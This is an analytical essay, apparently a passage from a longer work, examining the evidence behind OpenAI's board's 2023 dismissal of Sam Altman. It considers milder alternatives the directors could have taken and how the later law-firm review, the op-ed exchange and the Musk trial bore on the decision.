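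According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another, a description he confirmed at trial. The rest of the memo was more mixed. One section dealt with the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Another, on pitting people against each other, included an old dispute in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these terms unfair, but he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them, a complaint about indecision that has little to do with candor.

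Most of the memo also concerned how Altman treated his executives, so it was only indirect evidence of what he told the board. Sutskever knew some of it firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But much of the rest came from Murati, including the screenshots on GPT-4 Turbo, her own written review of Altman and the text messages between Altman and Brockman. She was also his source for a claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He did not ask Brockman about it, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him.

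Sutskever's memo suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, among others, but he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. He never asked Kwon about the legal exemption. Under questioning, he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he thought he knew. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

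This is a damaging admission about a document that contributed to Altman's brief removal. The directors had reason to be wary of asking around, since Sutskever believed that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he heard of them. But they needed to ask only Kwon, whose words were in dispute, and the question was simple. Before acting on a charge of lying, they could have risked that one conversation, even if they waited until the last day.

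### Murati under oath

Murati later confirmed the main points. Besides testifying about GPT-4 Turbo, she answered "not always" when lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, according to Futurism. She said he had set executives against one another. Robertson and colleagues noted her testimony that the problems continued after he came back, when he delayed or did not make controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

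She had no obvious reason to invent this in 2025, though by then she ran a competing company. She had supplied the screenshots and then wanted Altman back, and the subheading of *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) calls her story confused. But she could consistently have thought that Altman was unreliable and that OpenAI would collapse without him.

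Her testimony does not show that the directors were careful, because a claim nobody checked can turn out to be true by luck. The directors had the word of a senior executive who was in a position to know, and it proved accurate on the point that mattered most. They would have had reason to be more confident in it if they had checked.

The more important point in the directors' favour is that most of their case did not depend on Murati. Five of the six incidents would remain without the memo pages that came from her phone: the ChatGPT launch, the fund, the GPT-4 features, the Indian release and the conversation about McCauley. The outside directors learned of all five by other routes, and of most before the memos existed. According to Field, Toner described the concerns that Sutskever and Murati brought as advancing ones the board already had. CryptoRank reported that McCauley also testified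 to doubts about whether Altman was open enough with the board.

Outsiders are worse placed to judge Altman's candor than the directors were. The directors were in the room when he talked about the GPT-4 features, whereas the public mostly has Hagey's account. The court has released only parts of most of the 2025 depositions, as Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* noted, so nobody outside the case can read all of Toner's and McCauley's testimony.

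Altman's replies under oath were mostly general. He told Molo that he believed he was completely trustworthy, and when Molo said that people he had done business with had called him a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg reported. He conceded that he had at times not told the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), but this proves very little because almost anyone would have to concede the same.

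### When small deceptions add up

Farrow and Marantz found no single item that settled the matter, and the directors never said there was one. In her 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but that after years of such incidents the four directors had concluded they could not believe what he told them.

Several weak complaints can add up to strong evidence if each carries some weight and they are independent of one another. Suppose a director initially thinks the chief executive is nine times as likely to be careless as deceptive, and each incident is twice as likely to happen if he is deceptive. Six independent incidents multiply the odds of deception by 64, so she should now think deception about seven times as likely as carelessness. But if a single colleague with a grievance supplied all six, they count for roughly as much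 as one, and carelessness is still more than four times as likely as deception.

The real case falls somewhere in between, since the incidents came from several sources but the same few directors interpreted them. The incidents were also a biased sample, because Sutskever was collecting examples of lying, and anyone who searches years of a chief executive's messages for contradictions will find some. Nobody collected the times Altman told the board something awkward that he could have kept to himself, and his disclosure of the Helion investment suggests there were some.

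The direction of the errors is more telling. People who are merely careless make mistakes that hurt them about as often as mistakes that help them, but in each of these incidents, what Altman said or left out gave him more freedom from supervision. He said the panel had approved features it had not approved, and no one has reported him saying it had rejected features it had approved. This evidence would be stronger if the directors had also looked for errors that worked against him, but the pattern is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

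Zilis's testimony also implies that the board told Altman it wanted to know about launches like ChatGPT's. A chief executive can plausibly overlook something once, but an omission is harder to explain as an oversight after the directors have complained.

Besides carelessness and deceit, a third possibility is that Altman was indifferent to whether what he said was true. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of speaker, who cares only about the effect of his words. Murati's remark that Altman told people what they wanted to hear fits this description, as does the complaint, which TechCrunch attributes to his colleagues, about his conflict-averse style. Such a person might promise a research job to two people, or tell one director that another agrees with him, without planning to deceive anyone. He is about as bad for oversight as a liar, but whether dismissal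 was necessary depends partly on whether he would respond better to a warning.

Small failures of candor also add up, whatever the motive. Each false statement gives part-time directors more to check, until checking takes more time than they have, even if most of what they hear is true.

On this reasoning, the directors had sufficient grounds to conclude that they could not rely on Altman's word. The strongest evidence was the conversation about McCauley and the claim about the GPT-4 features, followed closely by the fund. The directors did not have proof that he had lied on purpose, and a jury should not have found fraud on this evidence. But a board deciding whom to trust with a company does not need as much proof as a jury deciding whether to punish someone.

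Other boards have dismissed chief executives over less. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's directors forced out Mark Hurd, under whom the share price had roughly doubled, after investigators found inaccurate expense reports connected with his relationship with a contractor. By most accounts the sums totaled no more than about $20,000, which was trivial for a company of that size. Many people thought the directors were fools, including Larry Ellison of Oracle, who soon hired Hurd. The directors said Hurd had repeatedly submitted false reports and could no longer lead effectively. They could prove this with the expense reports, but OpenAI's directors had no comparably strong evidence for any of their six incidents.

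### Whether dangerous technology changes the answer

A false expense claim at Hewlett-Packard, a printer maker, endangered nobody, but OpenAI was trying to build something that its own founders thought might be catastrophic if it went wrong. Industries with long experience of danger treat candor differently from other businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to give it information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, and to report, without being asked, anything they find that has significant implications for public safety. This legal requirement is almost exactly the standard of candor at issue here.

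The strictness is necessary because inspectors cannot wait for an accident to learn that reports were false. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that it had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants for many years. Japan's regulator thought that none of the defects posed an immediate danger, but nobody could believe the company's other records. Its president and chairman resigned, and by the following spring it had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

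Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that there is therefore no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. A director who doubts a model's safety can't check it the way an engineer can measure a cracked pipe. The director can only ask whether the right people followed the right process, and has to rely on an honest answer. In 2023 OpenAI also had no regulator comparable to a nuclear inspectorate, so the nonprofit's board was the main body with the power to stop a release. A false statement about a safety review therefore mattered more at OpenAI than it would have at a company that makes ordinary consumer products.

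This argument has limits. Toner described the safety board's methods as slapdash at first and only somewhat less so later. GPT-4 was less dangerous than a reactor, and Campbell's view that the Indian release posed no major risk seems right. The case for strictness is about habits, since the people who will run the reviews when models become dangerous are learning now whether anyone minds if they skip one.

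The stakes also make a hasty dismissal more dangerous. If a company's technology could do great harm, it matters who replaces the chief executive and whether the safety researchers stay. A director who expects Altman to be as candid as a nuclear operator should check evidence as carefully as a nuclear inspector, who would have called the plant's lawyer after reading in a colleague's memo that the lawyer had been misquoted.

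## Dismissal or a lesser measure

A board can have good reason to distrust its chief executive and still respond too harshly. Lawyers judge this by asking whether a measure is proportionate. German courts developed the idea to restrain the police. As the jurist Fritz Fleiner put it in 1911, the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons. A board's measure is proportionate if it meets three conditions.

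1. It would achieve the board's aim.
2. No milder measure would achieve it.
3. The harm it is likely to cause does not exceed the harm it prevents.

The law did not hold OpenAI's directors to this test. Delaware's courts ask whether a board's defence against a hostile takeover is reasonable in relation to the threat, but they apply no similar test when a board dismisses an officer. The test is still fair, because the directors claimed to have met it. In a statement on the Sunday after the dismissal, which Field quotes, they called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

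Whether dismissal was the only option depends on what the directors wanted to achieve. In the same statement, they complained that Altman's behavior had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and there are several ways to restore supervision. Sutskever seems to have wanted more than that. On WNYC Studios' programme, Marantz recounted Sutskever's growing feeling that Altman should not have "his finger on the button". No reporting duty could satisfy a director who objects to Altman himself. But supervision is the aim the board gave publicly, so the alternatives should be judged by whether they could have restored it.

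### Five alternatives

The four directors could have taken at least five lesser measures, alone or together.

| Measure | What it would have required | How Altman could have frustrated it | Time | What would remain if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal warning with written expectations | Four votes, and a list of what he must tell the board and when | Complying on paper while he rebuilt his majority | Days to write, three to six months to judge | Proof that he knew what the board expected |
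| Direct reporting to the board by executives and safety staff | A standing order, protection for people who speak up, directors with time to listen | Pressing staff to keep quiet, or leaving them out of decisions | A week or two to set up | Named witnesses with first-hand knowledge |
| Paid leave during an independent inquiry | Four votes, an acting chief executive, an outside law firm | Campaigning for his return | Three to four months | The evidence collected so far, and an acting chief executive who knew the job |
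| Appointing more independent directors first | Four votes and willing candidates | Winning Sutskever back before the vote | Weeks, or months if the directors disagreed | A larger board that no single director could tip |
| Negotiated departure | His consent, agreed terms and a successor | Refusing, or rallying staff and investors while he talked | Days to weeks | Very little, and he would know that the board wanted him gone |

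The times are rough estimates, but the one for the inquiry is based on the law-firm review that followed Altman's return. That review involved dozens of interviews, and OpenAI announced its result on 8 March 2024, according to Fortune (2024). That was about fifteen weeks after the two sides had agreed to hold it. An inquiry limited to the GPT-4 approvals, the fund and the conversation about McCauley might have taken half as long.

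### Warnings and promises

Most employers would start with a warning. Murati had already criticized Altman in a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave him directly. According to Field, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals was causing chaos, and that OpenAI tried to do everything at once because it was always under pressure to change priorities. She said Altman would tell her that some area was failing, but also that he might be wrong because he didn't know what was going on. She asked him to come to her for information and to raise his concerns with her, so that she didn't hear of them from others.

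Murati said in her deposition that her concerns were "completely management related", and the complaints that Field reports are about focus and authority, so they don't show that Altman ignored a warning about what he told the board. Murati also worked for him, and how he took her advice is a poor guide to how he would have taken an ultimatum from people who could dismiss him.

An episode from April 2023 is closer to a trial of a milder step. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, by the journalist Heath, quotes Toner's account of it from her deposition. Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that ran on language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already discussed conflicts in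 detail and had drawn the line at close involvement with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that having a customer on the board was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI.

Toner then phoned Altman. If the problem was how D'Angelo communicated, she argued, "surely, the next step would be to discuss that with him". Altman promised to do so. She later learned that Altman either had not spoken to D'Angelo or had said only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had wanted an excuse to remove a director who was governing more actively.

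This is Toner's version, and she was unsure of some details. If it is accurate, Altman accepted a milder measure and did not carry it out, which suggests that a warning that relied on his promises might have failed. But her intervention worked, since D'Angelo kept his seat.

The episode is awkward for Toner, too, because in April she had insisted on talking to a director before removing him. In November she and her colleagues did not give Altman that chance. Field and Lopatto's courtroom notes, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, record that neither he nor Brockman had been able to give his side, and that the board had not pulled their personnel files. Toner could answer that talking may fix clumsy communication but not lying. That distinction is reasonable, but the directors would still have learned something from how Altman explained himself, especially if they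 could have shown that his explanation was false.

Altman sometimes gave way when directors objected. He wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who was in talks to join the board. Toner testified that she, D'Angelo and McCauley called this very inappropriate, and Altman dropped the idea. She thought that even considering it showed "total disregard for the board's independence". But he had told them about it beforehand and listened to their answer, as oversight requires.

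A warning would therefore probably have improved the behavior that the directors could see, but they were more worried about what was hidden from them. Ordering the ferry manager to report every lifeboat drill accurately achieves little if the complaint is that he reports drills that never took place. The trustees would have to watch for the drills themselves or ask someone who does.

### Information that did not pass through Altman

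The directors had begun asking questions of their own. For example, Toner checked on the GPT-4 features, and according to the testimony Heath quotes, D'Angelo began the inquiry into the startup fund by emailing the board. In her 2024 interview, Toner said the directors had been trying to improve their processes in the months before the dismissal.

These efforts got results, but slowly, and only after someone outside the boardroom had raised the matter or a director had become suspicious. With direct reporting, Murati, Kwon and the head of the safety board could each have routinely briefed the outside directors every month without Altman in the room. Executives would also have found it easier to speak, since answering the board would have been part of their job and not an act of disloyalty.

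Altman could have interfered, and there is some evidence that he would have. By Hagey's account, as summarised in *OpenAI #12* by the blogger thezvi, Murati complained of what she saw as a toxic management style. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until Murati told him she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever's memo had a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". He admitted in his deposition that he had never spoken to the human resources chief, Diane Yoon, about the events it described, although she had been in the meetings. Her account could have settled whether Altman had been intimidating Murati or had simply wanted a witness.

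McCauley testified that people in the company had copied Altman's lying until there was "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit", as Field and Lopatto noted. If so, the directors would have needed to check the executives' reports as well. But they could have compared the reports with one another, and several people are less likely to tell the same false story than one person is to tell it alone.

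Even a good reporting system would have missed the most serious incident, because Altman allegedly made the misstatement about McCauley in a conversation between two directors. Removing Altman from the board but keeping him as CEO would have been a more direct remedy, since he would have had no vote on who supervised him and less reason to sit in on the directors' discussions.

### The dispute over new directors

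For much of 2023 the directors could not agree on whom to add to the board. The people they considered included Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all known for their work on AI safety. Toner testified that Altman dragged his feet, that he "contributed" significantly to the deadlock over adding a safety specialist, and that he generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. McCauley agreed that the failure to add independent members had made the directors' other concerns worse.

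Altman had a case. OpenAI was growing very fast, had a complicated partnership with Microsoft, and was about to let its staff sell shares worth billions of dollars. The board of such a company needs people who have run large companies. The outside directors' candidates also came from a small field with links to effective altruism, and appointing several of them would have strengthened the suspicion that one movement was taking over the board.

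Altman's suggestions included Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board that reinstated him. According to McCauley, D'Angelo interviewed Taylor during the search, and Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. A compromise candidate was hard to find because the two sides were arguing about who would judge Altman.

According to thezvi, the deadlock was Altman's blunder. He began the year with a loyal majority even without Sutskever, and he let three allies leave without replacing them. But the deadlock ended when Sutskever joined the outside directors. The four who removed Altman and Brockman on 16 November could instead have used the same written procedure to appoint two more directors, and Altman could not have stopped them.

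Adding directors would have made it safer to wait, though it would not have made Altman more candid. Sutskever's change of mind would have returned the six-person board to a three-to-three tie. If two new directors had sided with the outside directors, the vote would still have been five to three without him. The new directors might also have had experience running a dismissal, which Sutskever later said the board lacked.

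Appointing directors over the chief executive's objections would have shown him that he had lost his majority, which the four were anxious to hide from him. They would have needed to have the candidates ready and appoint them the same day, perhaps while also putting him on leave.

### Leave, or a negotiated exit

Of the alternatives to dismissal, putting Altman on leave would have depended least on his honesty. Outside lawyers would have read the messages and interviewed Kwon and Yoon while someone else ran the company. The directors would also have had to remove him from the board or get him to stay away from its meetings, since he could otherwise have voted on the inquiry into him and inspected the company's records.

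Altman would probably have fought being put on leave. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length from the New Yorker investigation, in which Farrow and Marantz described him flying home after the dismissal and setting up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". According to his phone records, he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day. He could have made the same calls while on leave, but his supporters would have found it harder to persuade colleagues to resign over an unfinished inquiry than over an unexplained dismissal. The directors could also have answered questions about their reasons by saying that lawyers were establishing the facts.

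At Uber, such steps led to a lasting departure. In February 2017, after a former engineer described sexual harassment there, the company hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder to investigate its culture. The board adopted his recommendations in June, and the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, took leave, partly to mourn his mother. A week later five large investors demanded his resignation, and he resigned. More than a thousand employees petitioned for his return, but he never ran Uber again. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's investors would have pushed to keep Altman. Still, Uber's directors had the findings of a months-long investigation when the petition arrived.

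The settlement that ended the crisis in November also included measures the directors might have imposed at the start, such as an outside inquiry, new directors and the loss of Altman's board seat. Altman and the staff evidently accepted those terms, but by then three of the four people who distrusted him were leaving the board, and he might have resisted the same terms from them.

There are hints that Altman might have agreed to leave. When he became chief executive, he made a private pact with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both of them thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact to The New Yorker, though Altman disputed how the reporters characterized it and Brockman called it informal. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has said that he once asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and that Altman chose without resisting. According to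 Field, Altman texted Murati early on the Monday after the dismissal that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

None of this would have given the board much leverage. The pact needed Brockman's agreement, and Brockman resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman. By the time Altman texted Murati, a job offer from Microsoft was taking shape and the staff were close to revolt, so he risked little by offering to leave. Before 17 November, the directors could have privately offered him a dignified exit, but they could hardly have threatened to publish their case, since it rested partly on Murati's screenshots. They could still have asked him to leave, but that would have warned him. A negotiated departure would have done the least damage if it had worked, but a failed attempt would have left the board in the weakest position.

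### Whether Altman could change

Some alternatives to dismissal assume that Altman could become more candid if the board insisted. On a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. He answered, "I can't change my personality," according to people on the call whom Farrow and Marantz interviewed.

Altman told the reporters that he did not recall saying this. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman did acknowledge having had some problems of this kind, attributed them to being a people pleaser, and said he had changed over time. So the remark, if he made it, does not match what he now says about himself.

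The remark "I can't change my personality" may not have been a confession that no warning would have worked, although people have understandably taken it as one. Altman was speaking to people who had just dismissed him without a hearing, and an exasperated person might say the same thing when asked to admit to being a liar. The people who remember the words are anonymous and may well include the directors who dismissed him. The call also came after the vote, so the remark cannot have been among the reasons for it. If the directors had asked him the same question a week earlier, his answer would have been much better evidence about whether to try something milder.

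The evidence on Altman's conduct after his return is mixed. Murati's complaints about his management continued, while Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact. Both accounts could be right, since a chief executive may well be frank with directors who have just confirmed him in his job and evasive with his executives. Neither account shows how he would have treated a board that had put him on notice.

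### Skipping the milder steps

One argument for going straight to dismissal is that a warning works only if the person warned tells the truth about whether he is complying. The directors had concluded that they could not believe Altman, so they could not have believed his progress reports. Toner said in 2024 that the two executives who came to the board in October 2023 had no hope that he would change and saw no point in giving him feedback. They worked with him every day, so they were better placed than part-time directors to judge whether he would change.

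Delay also risked losing the majority that could dismiss Altman. He had tried to get D'Angelo off the board in April and Toner off it in October. If he had succeeded with either during a six-month trial period, that majority would have disappeared, perhaps for good. It also seems to have been fragile, since Sutskever voted for the dismissal on Thursday and had signed the staff letter against it by Monday. A quiet warning would not have put the company at risk as the dismissal did, but Sutskever seems unlikely to have held firm through six months of pressure from Altman.

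This argument defeats the case for a formal warning and weakens the case for a negotiated exit, because both relied on Altman's word. It is much weaker against measures that did not require trusting him, such as having lawyers read his messages or adding two directors, who would have protected the majority.

The case against skipping a written warning or an inquiry is that a dismissal has to convince people outside the board. A warning would have set out exactly what Altman owed the board, and any later false statement would have been a breach that anyone could recognise. An inquiry would have given the directors signed statements in place of screenshots. Without either, they had to ask hundreds of employees to trust their judgement over that of a popular chief executive. Murati later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson and colleagues.

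Murati's case also shows how milder steps could have won the board allies, or at least shown it who they were. The directors had counted on her support but did not make her choose until after the vote. Toner later complained that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and had failed to see that she had "a pivotal role to play" in making the decision legitimate. If lawyers had asked Murati for a formal statement during an inquiry, she would have had to stand by her complaints or withdraw them while Altman was still only on leave. If she had refused, the directors would have found out before they removed him.

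Some invented numbers help to show which of these considerations matters most. Suppose a milder process has a one-in-five chance of restoring candor. If it fails, the board has an even chance of still having its majority, and a dismissal backed by a proper record then has a four-in-five chance of holding. The board succeeds if candor is restored or the dismissal holds, so its overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 52 per cent. Dismissing Altman at once is better if it has more than a 52 per cent chance of holding. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and if the other three thought the same, they would have put the chance of an immediate dismissal holding far above 52 per cent.

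Now suppose the board first appoints two directors, which raises the chance of keeping its majority to 90 per cent. The total rises to about 78 per cent. Even if Altman had no chance of reforming, the total would be 72 per cent, well above the figure for the milder process without new directors. On these assumptions, whether the directors could keep control during the process mattered more than whether Altman could change.

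The failed dismissal also did more harm than a failed lesser measure would have. If a warning or a period of leave had failed, the directors would have had a worse relationship with Altman and perhaps some resignations. When the dismissal failed, they lost all power to supervise him, which they had been trying to protect. A board that weighs its third condition properly has to count that loss, even if it thinks failure is unlikely.

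Dismissal would have achieved the board's aim if it had lasted, but the directors had not shown that it was the only measure that would. The most promising alternative was to appoint new directors, put Altman on leave and commission a short inquiry, all on the same day. This would have required the same four votes, and the board could still have dismissed him after the inquiry. The directors' best reply is that staff and investors might have treated leave as a dismissal under another name and forced the board to reverse it just as quickly.

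## What later reviews and verdicts decided

Since the dismissal, a law firm, a new board, a federal jury and many commentators have judged Altman or the directors. Most of these judgments were about narrower questions than whether the board was right, though people on both sides cite them as if they had settled it.

### The law-firm review

After Altman's return, the new board formed a committee of Taylor and Summers to oversee the promised inquiry. OpenAI (2023) announced that the committee had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Over three months, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers.

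In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about a page. It lists these findings.

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The board's announcement that day accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not stem from worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was moving, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
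- The directors thought the dismissal would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- They acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The review was more favorable to the old board than many people remember. Taylor told reporters that it had also concluded that the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). This finding counts against the theory that the board's complaint about Altman's candor was a pretext. Taylor had little reason to flatter the directors he had replaced, and Altman was sitting next to him when he said it.

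However, the directors could have sincerely believed that Altman misled them and been mistaken, and the summary would still be accurate. The phrase "breakdown in trust" also leaves open who was at fault. Altman accepted that description himself. "Clearly there was a breakdown of trust between me and the board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The lawyers examined the complaints that had reached the old board, along with some issues they found themselves. But the summary does not mention the startup fund, the GPT-4 approvals or the conversation about McCauley. It also does not say whether Altman told the directors anything false, so the public still has no answer from the review to the most important question about the grounds for dismissal.

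The finding about product safety is compatible with Toner's complaint of inaccurate statements about safety reviews. A director can object to a false report about a review without thinking that the product is dangerous, just as an airline's director can object to a forged maintenance record for a sound aircraft. The finding does not show that the directors were unconcerned about how OpenAI handled safety.

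### What "did not mandate removal" means

WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal was not required. This means only that the directors could have kept him, and does not settle whether they should have. Similarly, a landlord may usually begin to evict a tenant who is several months behind on rent but is not obliged to, so a judge who says an eviction was not required has not said it was wrong.

The finding about discretion implies that the old board could properly dismiss Altman and the new one could properly take him back on the same evidence, because a board has discretion when more than one decision is acceptable. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports criticism of how the old board acted, including its failure to hear Altman's side, but not of its right to act.

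The phrase still helps Altman's defenders. Lawyers who had found theft or fraud would be very unlikely to have written it, so it is decent evidence that they found neither. It also contradicts the directors' claim that removing Altman was "the only path", because if that were true, his conduct would have required removal.

The summary does not make clear what kind of requirement the lawyers meant. Delaware law almost never obliges a board to dismiss a particular officer, so if they meant a legal requirement, nearly any chief executive would meet that standard. If they meant that a sensible board could have kept Altman, the finding is more useful, but readers would need to know what conduct the lawyers had in mind.

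### A review without a report

WilmerHale seems never to have written a report. OODA Loop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted one and that OpenAI had not published it, but OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings. Altman later told Farrow and Marantz that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. An anonymous person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie" in a passage that thezvi quotes, though Altman may have been wrong about who attended.

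Many current and former employees told the two reporters they were shocked by the lack of disclosure. Some board members said continuing questions about the review's integrity could make another investigation necessary.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the review "mostly fake". He reads the New Yorker article as showing that Altman got Taylor and Summers to limit the review to narrow claims of possible crimes, so that finding no crime would count as an acquittal. In March 2024, he had cited a Washington Post report in which a person interviewed by WilmerHale said the firm had offered no way to share information confidentially. He took this as a sign that nobody wanted to find wrongdoing.

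That inference is too quick. Lawyers hired by a company to investigate it routinely warn witnesses that the company is their client and may disclose what the witnesses say, a practice that grew out of the Supreme Court's 1981 *Upjohn* decision. WilmerHale could not have promised to keep secrets from the committee that hired it. But the committee could have arranged for an intermediary to pass on anonymous information. The board announced an anonymous hotline for employees when the review ended, but it would have been more useful three months earlier, during the review.

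The lack of a written report may have a similar explanation, because opposing lawyers can sometimes obtain one. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether OpenAI had misled investors, and Musk had just sued the company for the first time. Other boards have accepted that risk. In 2017 Wells Fargo's independent directors published a report of more than 100 pages that criticised the bank's former chief executive by name, while the bank still faced lawsuits over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission.

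OpenAI defends the review by pointing to its scale and to the committee's statement that it gave the lawyers the resources and authority they needed. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the review was a sham, but a stronger one is that a sham would probably not have found that the old board described its reasons accurately. Most likely, the lawyers did real work and OpenAI published as little of it as possible. The public can rely on the summary for what the old board believed and how it acted, but not for what Altman did.

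### The new board's confidence in Altman

Along with the summary, Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". The three-member board that reached this conclusion included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman less than four months earlier.

D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may still have thought the dismissal was deserved but that a second attempt would ruin the company. The unanimous vote fits either explanation, because the new directors had to decide who should run OpenAI from then on. By then nearly all the staff had threatened to leave with Altman, which mattered a great deal to that decision but is weak evidence about whether he had been candid.

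The new board also tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and created more committees, including one responsible for the mission. Together with the hotline, these changes address several of the old board's complaints, including that directors had not known who owned a fund and that executives were afraid to speak up. The changes are some evidence that the new directors thought the problems were real, though they did not say their predecessors had been right.

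Taylor testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 about a takeover offer that OpenAI had received from a consortium led by Musk's xAI in February 2025, six months after Musk sued. Hairsine reported for Deutsche Welle that the offer had surprised Taylor because for-profit investors wanted to buy the nonprofit that Musk said he was protecting. This was useful evidence about Musk's motives, but it has no bearing on Altman's conduct in 2023.

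Another director, the AI safety researcher Jeremy Kolter, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so his evidence also concerns a later period. Summers had left the board before the trial, stepping down in November 2025 over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). His departure was unrelated to the review, but it left Taylor as the only one of the review's two overseers still on the board.

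### The exchange in The Economist

Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) described a week of "dueling op-eds" between the old and new directors in May 2024. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. According to Business Insider, they also stood by the dismissal, citing complaints from senior leaders.

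They did not directly dispute WilmerHale's finding. They wrote that whether such conduct should generally require a chief executive's removal was a discussion for another time, but argued that OpenAI was a special case because its board had to provide independent oversight and protect a public mission. They also complained that the company had given few specifics to support the finding. Their view that the board used its discretion well is compatible with the summary, since the lawyers said only that the board had discretion.

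Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' account a few days later, writing that the review had dismissed the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that this was a straw man, because the old board's stated complaint was about Altman's candor and it had never claimed to be acting on an immediate safety concern.

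Marcus is mostly right. The reply did address candor in one respect, since Taylor and Summers said they had found Altman forthcoming, but what he told them in 2024 did not show whether he had been candid with their predecessors. It was reasonable for them to respond about safety, because Toner and McCauley had written that his behavior undermined the board's oversight of internal safety protocols, and many readers would have taken that as a claim about safety. But the new directors had heard the lawyers' findings and could have said whether Altman misinformed the old board about those protocols. Instead they wrote that they regretted Toner's return to matters the review had already examined.

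### The Musk verdict

Musk's two main claims were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust created by his donations, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had filed both main claims too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they therefore did not reach the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

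The verdict had little to do with Altman's dismissal. Musk sued in August 2024, and the time limits were three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors therefore had to decide whether he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrongs before August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, so a suit over the dismissal would have been within either time limit by more than a year.

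A verdict on the merits also would not have settled whether the board was right to remove Altman. The jury would have decided whether Musk's gifts came with a binding condition and whether OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI could have betrayed its donors even if the board had no good reason to dismiss Altman.

At trial, Musk's lawyers used the dismissal to argue that even OpenAI's own board had not trusted Altman. "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," Molo told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI won on the time limits, which depended on what Musk had known and when, so a juror who thought Altman a habitual liar could still have voted for OpenAI. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Altman lies a lot but that his account of the break with Musk is more accurate than Musk's.

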